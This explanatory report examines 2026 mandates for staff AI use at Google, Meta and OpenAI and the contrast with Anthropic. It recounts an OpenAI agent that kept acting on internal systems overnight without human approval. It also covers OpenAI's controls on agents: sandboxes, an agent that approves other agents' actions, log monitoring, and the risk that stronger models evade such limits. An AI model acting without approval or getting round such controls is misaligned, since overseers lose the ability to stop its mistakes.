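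In September 2026 Google relaxed the restriction and expanded engineers' access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to employees cited by Business Insider. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that engineers use the model through Antigravity, subject to quotas. A Google spokesperson confirmed that engineers may use selected outside models alongside Gemini for specialised work.

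Google's arrangement had become much like Microsoft's, with engineers working in the company's own software but able to choose a rival's model inside it. This eases the burden of the mandate on engineers whose tasks are beyond Gemini, while the quotas keep most work on the in-house model. It is now harder to draw conclusions about Gemini from figures for Antigravity use inside Google, since some of that use may be Claude.

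One risk of relying on Claude is that Anthropic could in principle cut off Google's access to its models, as Wired reported it did to OpenAI in 2025. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which may make that less likely.

### What "half of new code" means

Google has published several figures for how much of its code AI writes. The share was 25% of new code in late 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, and Google later reported 30% on its blog. In February 2026, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi told investors on an earnings call that the figure was about half. Ashkenazi also said that human engineers review this code.

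The figure covers new code, though some retellings left out the word "new" and implied that AI had written half of everything Google runs. Most of the company's older code predates these tools. The published figure does not show whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or how it treats a passage that an agent drafts and an engineer then rewrites. Part of the rise from 30% to 50% could come from a different way of counting. According to the blog, AI "helps" generate code, which could include a tool that finishes a line as the engineer types. Particle.news attributed the half to agents, which would be a much bigger change in how people work.

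Several outlets compared Google's figure, half of its code written by AI, with a claim by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, that AI writes almost all of Anthropic's code. The comparison may have helped motivate Brin's campaign, but it is a poor measure of the gap between the two companies' models, because Google has far more old software to maintain and the two may count AI-written code differently.

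The share of code written by AI can rise without products reaching users sooner. One Google employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure of writing code but that "everything else has become the bottleneck", naming slow tests, slow builds and delays in human review. This is one person's view, but it is plausible, because if agents double the number of proposed changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, changes wait longer for review or get less attention. 404 Media also reported one source's estimate that staff were sharing dozens of new anti-AI memes inside Google every week.

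### The gap in coding and the Gemini 4 releases

Brin's memo did not close the gap quickly. In July 2026 one employee told Axios "We're behind", and a DeepMind employee who had worked on training models said that Google had neglected agentic coding while it raced to defend its search business from ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Google disputed that morale was holding back its models. By August the company had delayed its new flagship Gemini by two months, after internal tests showed that it still trailed rivals in coding and other areas, according to two of Reuters' sources.

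Two people told Reuters that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for coding. Requiring staff to use internal agents cannot solve either problem, and it increases the demand for computing power. Google also lost people who were working on AI coding, including John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who was working on it in April and had left for Anthropic by July. Axios did not report why he left. On August 5 Kavukcuoglu, one of the leaders of the coding effort, replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind.

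By late November Google was presenting Gemini 4, a newer generation of models, as a tool for programmers. On November 30 it published *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), in which Varun Mohan, the head of Antigravity, describes how agents and Gemini 4 are changing software engineers' everyday work.

Mohan runs the product he is describing, so the article is weak evidence on whether Gemini has caught up with Claude at coding. If it has, required use by staff is only one possible cause, alongside the strike team, the change of leadership and heavy spending on computing.

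## Meta: reviews, coding targets and a switch to its own tool

Meta tied AI use to pay more openly than Microsoft or Google did. In November 2025 it told employees that their results with AI would count in performance reviews from 2026, and several engineering groups set numerical targets for AI-assisted code. During 2026 Meta also steered engineers away from Anthropic's Claude and towards its own coding agent, recorded employees' computer activity to train AI, and cut about 8,000 jobs. In September it removed AI use from its review guidance.

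### Gale's memo

Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, announced in a memo obtained by Business Insider that "AI-driven impact", Meta's term for results achieved with AI, would be a new "core expectation" of employees. Managers would consider how employees used AI to deliver results and whether they built tools that made work more productive, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026*. An engineer might meet the expectation by using an agent to speed up a slow page, or by building a tool that drafts the team's weekly report.

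Meta applied a softer rule to its 2025 reviews, which began on December 8. Managers were to leave out individual figures for AI use and adoption, so low usage was not supposed to count against an employee. Employees could describe their successes with AI in their self-reviews, and Meta promised to reward "exceptional" impact.

The exclusion mattered because Meta already tracked employees' AI use on dashboards and ran an internal game, "Level Up", that awarded badges for trying the tools. The memo also introduced an "AI Performance Assistant" to help staff write reviews, and some employees were already drafting theirs with Metamate, Meta's internal chatbot.

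Vishal Shah, the vice president in charge of Meta's metaverse products, asked for far more than Gale did. He told staff to "Think 5X, not 5%" in a message reported in 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’*. Shah wanted AI in every major codebase and workflow, and expected product managers and designers to build prototypes and fix bugs themselves. The published extracts include no way to measure a fivefold increase in speed, so the figure seems to have been more a slogan than a target.

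### From rating to bonus

Meta introduced AI-driven impact as a criterion at about the same time as Checkpoint, its review system with four ratings. Those ratings normally bring bonuses of between zero and twice the base amount, but Angelo reported that a few top performers could receive up to three times the base.

Checkpoint mostly rewards people. If managers gave each rating to the share of staff that Meta predicted, and everyone had the same base bonus, the average payout would be about 124% of the base, even without counting the largest awards. But ratings now affect bonuses more often, because Checkpoint has two review cycles a year and pays a bonus after each.

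Meta planned to start Checkpoint in the middle of 2026, according to Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) had already described the AI criterion as fully active in February. Both reports can be right, since work done in January could count towards a summer rating. Employees would then have worked under the criterion for months before seeing how it affected bonuses.

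No published document shows how much weight AI-driven impact carried in a rating. Meta's performance system tracked hundreds of measures, including token use and AI-assisted coding, according to *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, 龙's Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Each measure may have counted for very little, but employees could not easily tell, and some came to equate high token use with a good rating.

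### Four targets that measure different things

Separately from the reviews, parts of Meta set numerical AI coding targets for their engineers. People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage* summarised four of these targets from internal documents that Business Insider had reviewed.

| Group | Period | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Creation organisation, which works on Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger | First half of 2026 | 65% of engineers write more than 75% of their committed code with AI |
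| Central product teams | Late 2025 | AI agents assist with 55% of code changes |
| Mid-level and senior engineers | Not reported, possibly also late 2025 | 80% adopt tools such as DevMate, Metamate and Gemini |
| Scalable Machine Learning, which builds AI infrastructure | February 2026 | 50% to 80% of code is AI-assisted |

Committed code is code that an engineer has saved to the shared codebase. The creation organisation could meet its target with AI writing only about half of its code, not 75%. This would happen if 65% of the engineers just passed the 75% threshold, the rest used no AI and everyone wrote the same amount.

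The four measures can also give opposite results for the same team. Suppose two teams each have ten experienced engineers, and every engineer commits 1,000 lines of code in a month. In Team A, seven engineers have agents write 80% of their lines and bundle the work into four large changes each. The other three write everything by hand and make 12 small changes each. In Team B, all ten engineers have agents write 60% of the lines in every change.

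| Measure | Target | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with more than 75% of their code written by AI | 65% | 70% | 0% |
| Changes that agents assisted | 55% | 44% | 100% |
| Engineers who use the tools | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| Code that AI assisted | 50% to 80% | 56% | 60% |

Team B uses agents for everything, yet scores zero on the creation organisation's measure because nobody passes 75%. Team A meets that target even though three of its members never use the tools. It fails the measure based on changes because those three split their work into small changes. None of the measures covers quality, so they don't show whether either team's code is better.

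A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's performance systems reward the outcomes employees achieve with AI, not AI use alone. This may well be true, since the targets applied to groups and no document ties them to individual reviews. But it leaves open how those systems treat an engineer who achieves the same outcome without AI. If two engineers each fix a serious fault in a day and only one uses an agent, only that engineer has AI-driven impact to report.

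### From Claude to MetaCode

Meta's engineers did much of their AI-assisted work with other companies' tools. Meta spent billions of dollars on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in 2026, according to *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, an August newsletter from The Information. The company hoped its in-house coding agent, MetaCode, would help it reduce that bill and catch up with both suppliers.

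In July, Maher Saba, the vice president in charge of applied AI engineering, asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode. Engineers received coloured badges on their internal profile pages based on how many changes they contributed. The target was light, since it left engineers plenty of work to do with other tools, and The Information reported no penalty for missing it.

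The request was meant to collect corrections. For example, an engineer might ask MetaCode to add a privacy setting to a page, and MetaCode might propose a change that calls an internal function Meta has replaced. The engineer puts in the current function and submits the correction. Meta can then fix what caused the mistake in the tool, perhaps by giving it newer documentation.

Meta also uses corrections in post-training, when a developer refines a model already trained on a huge amount of text. A correction can show the model both its own attempt and a version an expert accepted. If the next model makes fewer mistakes, engineers have more reason to use MetaCode and can try it on harder work, which produces more useful corrections.

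In the memo, Saba reported that MetaCode had about 7,000 weekly users and that employees' corrections had led to more than 800 fixes. That is roughly one fix for every nine weekly users, so most of them had probably not prompted one. Saba also credited staff use with improving the coding ability of Muse Spark 1.1, then Meta's latest model, and with raising MetaCode's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. These claims come from an executive who was asking people to use the tool more, and The Information did not report the size of the benchmark gain.

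As with Google's rule, engineers can meet the weekly minimum with easy tasks, which produce few useful corrections. The badges make this worse, because a difficult task takes longer but still counts as one change.

Meta also had to keep the output of rivals' models out of its training data. If the engineer in the example asked Claude to repair the function and submitted its answer, Meta would be training its model on Claude's output. The Next Web (2026) called this distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it gains the other's skills.

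For this reason, Meta limited the use of Claude Code and Codex in its applied AI engineering division. It also told some teams to pause tasks that relied on them, The Information reported in June. Some of the people building MetaCode therefore had less freedom to use rival tools than engineers elsewhere in the company. Google, by contrast, had allowed some DeepMind teams to use Claude Code while barring most other engineers from it.

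Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reports that the number of Claude Code users at Meta had fallen from about 60,000 to 30,000 by October. The May layoffs of about 8,000 people cannot explain the whole fall. Claude Code still had more than four times as many users as MetaCode had in the summer, but MetaCode may have grown since then, and the two figures may count users differently.

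Meta does not appear to have released MetaCode to the public. On August 5, 2026, it released a different coding agent, Muse Code, in public beta. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) reported that Muse Code runs in a terminal on a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2, and splits large jobs among several agents working in parallel. Meta's developer site page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Muse Code as a product but does not mention MetaCode.

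Published accounts do not show how much the two tools have in common. Customers may still benefit from the employees' corrections, which helped improve an earlier version of the model behind Muse Code. Outsiders can test the released Muse Spark models, but not the tool that Meta's engineers use. Watermelon, the next model due to learn from the corrections, had not been released at the time of Saba's memo.

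### Recording clicks and keystrokes

Meta also collected training data from employees who never submitted a correction. In April 2026 it started the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded the clicks, keystrokes and browsing activity of US employees. An agent that operates a computer has to learn which menu to open and where to click, and ordinary text contains few examples of these actions. Zuckerberg defended the programme at an internal meeting by saying that "AI models learn by watching really smart people do things," according to *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026).

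The programme did not require anyone to use AI, so it was not an AI-use mandate. But it was more intrusive than MetaCode, where engineers decide which corrections to submit. Recording keystrokes can capture personal messages as well as work, such as a message to a colleague about a sick child.

More than 1,600 employees signed a petition to end the programme, and some compared Meta to a "data extraction factory". Meta suspended it on June 22, after private conversations and performance data had accidentally become accessible to all staff. The recordings included exchanges between American and European employees, which could have drawn European regulators' attention. Meta said it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data.

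Meta described the suspension as a pause while it investigated the data problem, and did not agree to the petitioners' demand. The programme was still on hold in early September, when two employees told WIRED that it had damaged trust in the company's AI tools. Some of their colleagues hesitated to connect their personal email and calendars to Hatch, a new agent Meta was testing on its staff.

### Smaller teams, reassignments and layoffs

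While employees were adapting to the new review criterion, Meta's leaders were planning for a much smaller workforce. In January 2026 Zuckerberg and other executives met in Hawaii and drew up Project Organization Transformation, or Project OT. AI would take over much of the daily work, and many teams would shrink by 60% through layoffs and transfers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* took these details from a Reuters investigation. An internal presentation showed teams of three to five people doing work that had taken 10 to 20. Meta planned one round of layoffs for May and another for November.

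Meta had also begun experimenting with smaller teams. It reorganised a 1,000-person team in Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, into "pods" whose members had titles such as AI Builder and AI Pod Lead, People Matters reported. Engineers in the pods could take on design work.

The larger changes came in May. On May 18, Gale told staff that Meta was moving 7,000 workers into new groups focused on AI products, including agents and apps, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). The new structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams", and Gale expected it to make the work more rewarding. The match with MetaCode's 7,000 weekly users seems to be a coincidence. On May 20, Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce, some 8,000 people.

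Not everyone who moved got to build AI products. The Pragmatic Engineer reported in May that, in several teams, Meta had assigned 20% to 40% of the engineers to data labelling (preparing and marking examples for a model to learn from). Some employees complained anonymously to the American press about "mind-numbing" tasks, including work that might help to automate their own jobs.

Zuckerberg called off planning for the November layoffs the night before the May cuts. By then, Reuters reported, many employees were in open revolt over the company's AI plans. WIRED, drawing on Reuters, linked the cancellation to a rise in software bugs associated with reliance on AI and to slow progress on agents. Zuckerberg has said he does not expect more mass layoffs in 2026.

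This sequence does not show that the mandate caused the layoffs. Gale's memo came two months before the Hawaii meeting, and a company can want its staff to use AI without planning to dismiss them. Meta said the earlier cuts in Reality Labs and recruitment had no direct link to its AI strategy. Meta also had a reason to save money whether or not its staff used AI tools. It planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025, and The Straits Times reported that the job cuts were helping to pay for this.

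The executives' expectations about AI may explain both policies. Leaders who believe that agents will soon do most of the work have reason to make everyone learn to use them and to plan for fewer people. Gergely Orosz of The Pragmatic Engineer concludes that Meta's AI initiatives were meant to let it lay off as many employees as possible. The quoted documents are evidence of a plan for much smaller teams, but they do not show that this was the purpose of every AI initiative. Orosz also guesses that Meta planned to cut 30% to 40% of the whole company.

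Meta seems to have cut staff because it expected productivity gains that it did not yet have. Some teams lost 30% to 40% of their people and struggled to cope, according to Orosz. He spoke to teams whose key engineers had moved to data labelling. Those engineers took knowledge of their systems with them, and such losses can also make a firm more dependent on its AI tools.

### The July lawsuit

In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, about two dozen employees argue that Meta broke US antidiscrimination laws when it chose whom to lay off in May. They allege that Meta made the choice using AI tools and data from monitoring keystrokes and other activity, according to The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026).

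The suit also alleges that employees' AI use correlated with labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled". Workers on health or family leave say that they could not accumulate use while away and that Meta unfairly penalised them for it. An employee on leave for three of the first five months of the year will have used about two-fifths as many tokens as a colleague who worked throughout and used AI at the same rate. A company could avoid this by comparing use per week worked, but the court will have to determine whether Meta used such figures in the layoffs at all.

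Meta has denied the allegations, and the case is continuing. The Model Capability Initiative started in April, so it could have supplied at most a few weeks of data before the layoffs, although Meta had other records of AI use.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with WIRED's report that Meta's earlier review guidance referred to employees' "AI Native" designation, though perhaps managers did not act on the label. Even if managers had used it in reviews, that would not prove that Meta used it to select people for dismissal.

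### Meta takes AI use out of reviews

On September 1, 2026, Saba and another executive, Santosh Janardhan, told engineers in a memo that Meta "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Managers should instead consider the quality and speed of an engineer's work and the complexity and scope of the problems, according to 龙. The memo also removed references to particular AI tools and instructions to use AI for particular tasks.

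Meta changed its review guidance in the same week. The old version included criteria such as "usage of AI", but the new one said good outcomes "can be supported by AI or other means", WIRED reported. An engineer who fixes a serious fault by hand should now get the same credit as one who uses an agent. Checkpoint was not due to start until the middle of the year, so the old criterion may have counted in only one round of ratings.

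Clayton said the update only emphasised that Meta had always evaluated employees on their contributions. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had indeed warned staff in April against using AI tools just for the sake of using them. But some employees had understood that use itself mattered, and they told WIRED that the new wording freed them from pressure to use AI where it made no sense.

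Meta also had less need to promote AI use by September. Saba and Janardhan wrote that agents were assisting with 93% of its code changes, though this figure does not show how much of each change an agent wrote. In late 2025, Meta had set a goal of 55% for its central product teams. Heavy use had also become expensive, and Meta had started rationing it a couple of months after an employee took down an unofficial leaderboard of token use in April.

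At the same time, Meta was encouraging staff to try Hatch, which can browse the web and operate other programs by itself. Hatch uses more tokens than older chatbots and coding assistants. Pearl (2026) saw a contradiction between promoting it and cutting back on token use in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*. Meta did not require anyone to use Hatch, so it falls outside the mandate. Some employees were happy to have it book their personal appointments, while others feared its success would lead to more job cuts. Employees also told WIRED they thought management still wanted proof that they could use AI well.

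## OpenAI: agents as the default way to work

OpenAI published its expectations itself, so the evidence for them is firmer than that from the leaked memos at Microsoft, Google and Meta. In February 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, posted about how the company was reorganising its technical work around agents and gave two goals for March 31. The first was for an agent to be the "tool of first resort" for technical tasks. The second was for agents to have a default setup that OpenAI had evaluated as safe, but that was still productive enough for most workflows to need no extra permissions.

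Under this workflow, an engineer with a failing test asks an agent to find the cause before opening a code editor, and can take over if the agent gets stuck. Brockman's post set a deadline for making this the default, but mentioned no penalty, quota, token target or performance rating. That makes it milder than Brin's demand two months later that Google's Gemini engineers "must be forced" to use agents.

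The agent is usually Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 for software development and later extended to documents, data analysis and other office work. OpenAI staff used Codex widely before Brockman's post. In December 2025 Romain Huet of OpenAI said that more than 92% of technical staff used it and that it reviewed every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Huet also said that engineers who used Codex got about 70% more pull requests merged, though the most productive engineers may simply have been the first to adopt it.

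Brockman therefore had little need to persuade engineers to try Codex, but he wanted them to turn to it earlier and for more of their work. In an April interview with Kantrowitz, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that the models released around December 2025 had raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could handle from about 20% to about 80%. At 20%, he said, using an agent was "kind of a nice thing to do", but at 80% people had to rebuild their workflows around it.

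### How the default is built

Among other steps, Brockman recommended that each team name an "agents captain" to work out where agents fit into the team's work, so that colleagues don't all have to discover the same tricks. In a July talk posted by OpenAI (2026), the company's economist Drew Johnston said that entire departments had switched from chatbots to agents within two or three weeks in April. He thought that once the tools worked, switching mostly required a champion and a team willing to rethink its habits. This is an insider's impression, but such sudden changes suggest that colleagues were copying each other.

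Teams also write instruction files, which an agent reads before it starts work on a project. When the agent makes a mistake, someone adds the missing information to help the next person who delegates a similar task. Every, a technology publication, reported from inside OpenAI in mid-2026 that this had changed the work of Molly O'Connor, a data platform engineer. O'Connor used to fix a fault and move on, but now may also update the company's shared Codex instructions so that Codex can correct similar faults itself.

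A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a recurring job, sometimes with small programs attached. James Katz's infrastructure team wrote one that lets approved staff get data from an internal export system by asking Codex in plain English. Previously they had to write a precise query in SQL, a database language. Within a couple of weeks, the skill accounted for more than half of the system's use. Katz then had to handle the skill's unusual cases and document undocumented parts of the system, which took time from the team's other work. Anyone who still preferred to write queries by hand was now using the less common method, while the system's maintainers were busy supporting the other one.

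Agents can only do this kind of work if they can operate the company's internal tools, so Brockman asked teams to give them access. Brezak Brkan reported in *OpenAI Shares How They’re Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads* that staff bring Codex into calls about serious outages to help find the cause. In weekly analytics reviews, they start Codex tasks instead of assigning follow-up work, and can have answers 20 minutes later, before the meeting ends. An analyst who answers by hand the next day would now look slow, even if the answer is better.

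Brockman also asked teams to structure their code for agents, for example with fast tests and clear boundaries between components. An agent can then change one component and find out within seconds whether it has broken anything. These changes and good instruction files help people too, so they make delegation easier without making manual work harder. Manual work becomes harder when a team stops maintaining the manual process, or when agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

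The last step limits this delegation by requiring a human to be accountable for any code that enters the shared codebase, including code written by agents. Brockman told Kantrowitz that if an agent breaks a website, "it's not really the agent's fault. It's your fault."

### A product with no hand-written code

One OpenAI team had already gone much further than Brockman asked. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months of building an internal product under a rule that people could not write any of the code. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and project management tools. The team started with three engineers in late August 2025 and grew to seven. By February 2026 the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Lopopolo estimated that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no team built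 the same product by hand for comparison.

Progress was slow at first. Under the rule, engineers could not write the code themselves when an agent struggled, so they had to work out what it lacked and supply that. For example, Codex could not check on screen whether a change had worked, so the team gave it a way to start its own copy of the application, click through it and take screenshots. Codex could then reproduce a bug, fix it and check the result. Engineers who are allowed to write the code themselves can skip this work, which is one reason a strict default can improve the tools faster than a voluntary one.

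The team also had to move information into the project's files, because an agent can't see decisions made in a chat channel it has no access to. They first tried one huge instruction file, but it left the agent less room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. They also wrote automatic checks whose error messages include instructions for fixing the fault. Lopopolo accepted code that did not always suit human tastes, as long as it was correct, maintainable and readable by future agents.

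The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. If these added a million lines in total, each averaged about 670 lines, and each engineer was responsible for more than 2,300 new lines a day. Few people could review that much code carefully and still do other work. The team made human review optional and had other agents do most of the reviewing. Those agents often merged the changes as well.

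This is hard to reconcile with Brockman's rule. An engineer can be accountable for code they haven't read, just as a newspaper editor is accountable for articles that other people checked, but the editor can usually find out who checked an article and what they knew. Lopopolo wrote that humans still set priorities and validate outcomes. That oversight may be enough for an internal product whose faults are easy to fix.

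Agents also copied bad patterns that were already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their standards down as rules and had Codex check for violations on a regular schedule. Lopopolo said the team did not know whether code written entirely by agents would stay coherent over years.

Every found that another OpenAI team does have people look at all pull requests. The team maintains the company's data analytics agent, which more than 5,000 employees use. Codex helps the author test and refine a change, a separate Codex reviewer examines it, and human reviewers concentrate on large or risky changes. Accountability has still become harder to enforce. Emma Tang, who leads a data infrastructure team, said the team's pull requests had increased five- to tenfold in a year, with many coming from people in non-technical jobs. When something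 breaks, the author often does not understand the code well enough to help, and Tang said that "nobody owns it anymore except us."

Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said on a podcast that every pull request at OpenAI must now pass an automatic AI security check, which can block it from being merged, according to 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. This is stricter than Brockman's goal because even changes written entirely by hand must go through the AI check.

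### Fewer permission requests and demonstrated safety

Codex prompts the user for permission before doing anything outside the limits its administrators set. Each request gives a person the chance to stop a mistake, but it also interrupts the work. An engineer running five agents could spend much of the day answering requests, and people who see too many start approving them without reading them. Fewer requests can therefore be safer, provided the important ones remain.

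Brockman's permissions goal combines two conflicting aims: safe agents and few permission requests. OpenAI could eliminate nearly all permission requests by letting agents do anything, or make agents very safe by letting them do almost nothing. Requiring both rules out these extremes, but only if a productive setup can fail the safety evaluation, and Brockman did not publish a pass mark for it.

Every described a case that shows the attraction and the danger of letting agents act without waiting for approval. One night an agent on a researcher's laptop found that a data export had failed. It reported the problem in the company's chat system, but both the researcher and Katz, the engineer on call, were asleep. The agent kept investigating with the internal tools it already had, and the researcher had the data by morning. Waiting for permission would have delayed it for hours, but nobody would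 have been awake to stop it if it had misdiagnosed the fault and altered the wrong system.

In May, OpenAI (2026) described its controls on staff use of Codex. The main one is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files an agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. For example, if an engineer asks Codex to update a currency converter, it can edit the project's files and run its tests without asking. It needs approval to download exchange rates from an unfamiliar website, because that is outside the sandbox's limits. Staff cannot override the limits that administrators impose.

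The approval no longer has to come from the engineer. With a feature called Auto-review, Codex sends the planned action and some recent context to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions, and some high-risk ones if the user has given enough authority for them. OpenAI says that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often, and that the feature did well on the company's tests of dangerous actions before staff began using it.

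These tests are the main public evidence that OpenAI evaluated its default for safety. The company measured convenience on a sample of internal use from March 2026. It measured safety on partly artificial data because ordinary work at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to test on. This is a sensible way to study rare events, but artificial cases cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include. OpenAI also built both agents and the tests, and a weakness shared by both agents could let a harmful action through.

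The company also keeps logs of what staff ask Codex to do, which tools it uses and which actions are approved. If security software raises an alert, another AI agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to track adoption and see where the sandbox interrupts people most. Engineers can use this information to find limits that get in the way, but they can't judge from the number of interruptions whether relaxing a limit is safe. The May account describes the controls in detail but gives no results on how well they work.

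A safety evaluation also applies only to the model tested, because a more capable one may get around limits that held its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and OpenAI isolated it more strictly and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. Before staff could use it, Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests for harmful behaviour that the developers did not intend. So OpenAI did not assume that a default it had judged safe in March would be safe for every later model.

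### The June study of OpenAI's staff

In June 2026 OpenAI published *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how its own staff and customers use Codex. It compares OpenAI workers with people who had accounts through other employers and people with individual accounts. Automated classifiers sorted requests by type of work, so that researchers did not have to read anyone's messages. The researchers took each OpenAI employee's department from company records.

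Their main measure was Codex's share of the output tokens (the text a model writes) from Codex and ChatGPT combined over 28 days. The data ended on June 11. A high share means people have moved from OpenAI's chatbot to its agent.

Engineers switched to Codex first. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the average engineer got more than half of their output tokens from Codex by December 2025 and 99% by June. For the average employee in the legal and recruiting departments, the share was close to zero in January and about 20% in early April, then reached roughly 75% within a month and more than 85% by June.

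The amount of AI-written text also grew quickly. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median worker's output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. The rise was at least tenfold in every department. Part of the increase comes from the switch to agents, which use more tokens than chatbots.

The heaviest users run many agents at once. On June 11, the median employee who used Codex that day had it working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since April 7. The total can exceed 24 hours because the researchers added together the time of agents running in parallel. Seventy-one hours equals about three agents working around the clock, or nine working eight hours each. In the week before June 11, nearly 29% of OpenAI's users had at least five agents running at once. About two-thirds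 of users at other organisations never ran more than one at a time.

### How 85% and 99.8% can both be true

OpenAI reported that Codex accounted for more than 85% of output tokens for the average worker, but 99.8% of all output tokens at the company. The first figure counts every worker equally, and the second counts every token equally. Suppose a company has ten workers:

| | Workers | Output tokens each | Of which from Codex | Codex share |
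|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 8 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100% |
| Light users | 2 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 30% |

The average worker's Codex share is (8 × 100% + 2 × 30%) ÷ 10, or 86%. Codex accounts for 80,060,000 of the ten workers' 80,200,000 tokens, or 99.8%. The two light users are a fifth of the staff and still do most of their AI work in ChatGPT, but they generate only about 0.25% of the tokens.

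The gap between the average engineer's share and the overall share is much wider outside OpenAI. At other organisations, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined. A company that reported only the total could make a tool used heavily by a few people look like everyone's normal way of working. At OpenAI the figure for the average worker is also high, so the shift to Codex was broad. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) gives a simpler measure of that breadth, the share of employees who use the agents, and notes that all the data came from OpenAI.

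### What the study leaves open

OpenAI sells Codex, and the study's findings are good advertising for it. Two of the study's authors, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, hold university posts but worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check the internal data. The authors acknowledge that OpenAI is unusually favourable to agents and is not a typical company. Its staff know the models well, often share tips and face no limits on how much AI they use.

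More tokens do not necessarily mean more useful work, and the study does not measure whether the work got better or reached customers sooner. On Tang's team, more code also led to delayed data processing and dashboards that failed to load.

The study also cannot show how much Brockman's goals mattered, because they came in the same months as stronger models, new versions of the Codex app, training sessions and encouragement from managers. Most engineers' AI use had shifted to Codex before he published them. Legal and recruiting, whose ordinary work was not the "technical tasks" he had named, changed fastest after the deadline. The goals may still have helped, since skills and tools that engineers had prepared by March would have made it easier for lawyers to start in April. OpenAI could have separated these effects by introducing captains and shared skills on some teams before others while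 giving every team the same models.

Johnston and colleagues argue that models alone cannot explain adoption, because if they did, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. Nearly all of OpenAI's workers use Codex every week, but only 17.3% of users with accounts through other employers had used it in the previous 28 days. The comparison supports the researchers' view that training and support matter. But many OpenAI employees get new models before the public does, according to Every, so some of the difference may come from better models.

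### The March deadline and unreleased models

OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it met either of the March goals. Brockman spoke to Kantrowitz just after the deadline and described wide adoption of Codex inside the company, but did not say whether staff had met the goals.

The June figures do not show whether agents became the tool of first resort, because they compare Codex only with ChatGPT. An engineer who asked Codex one question a month and never opened ChatGPT would have a Codex share of 100%, even if they wrote nearly all their code by hand. But within weeks of GPT-5.5's release, adoption of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI was close to 100%, and Every reported that engineers did most of their work in it. This suggests that OpenAI had largely reached the goal for engineers by the summer, though not necessarily by March 31.

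The permissions goal is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published the share of workflows that ran without extra permissions by the deadline, or said which setup it counted as the default. Auto-review did make requests to users much rarer, and OpenAI evaluated it before staff used it.

OpenAI also has not published how much staff work runs on unreleased models, and the June study does not break down tokens by model. Staff do use unreleased models for some of their ordinary work. OpenAI said it rolled out Astra internally "weeks before launch", and its developer and marketing teams used the model with Codex to turn three hours of footage into a promotional video.

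OpenAI first released Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had delayed the release for several weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. Such a delay gives staff more time with a model the public cannot use, unless the company also restricts internal use.

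## Anthropic: heavy use without a reported mandate, and a waiting period

Nobody appears to have reported a rule, target or review criterion that requires Anthropic's staff to use AI, and the company's main study of its own staff does not mention one. This is weak evidence that no mandate exists, because a firm with a mandate might omit it from research that also advertises its product. But Anthropic's staff use AI at least as heavily as staff at companies that pushed for it, so Anthropic is a useful contrast with them.

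### What staff reported in 2025

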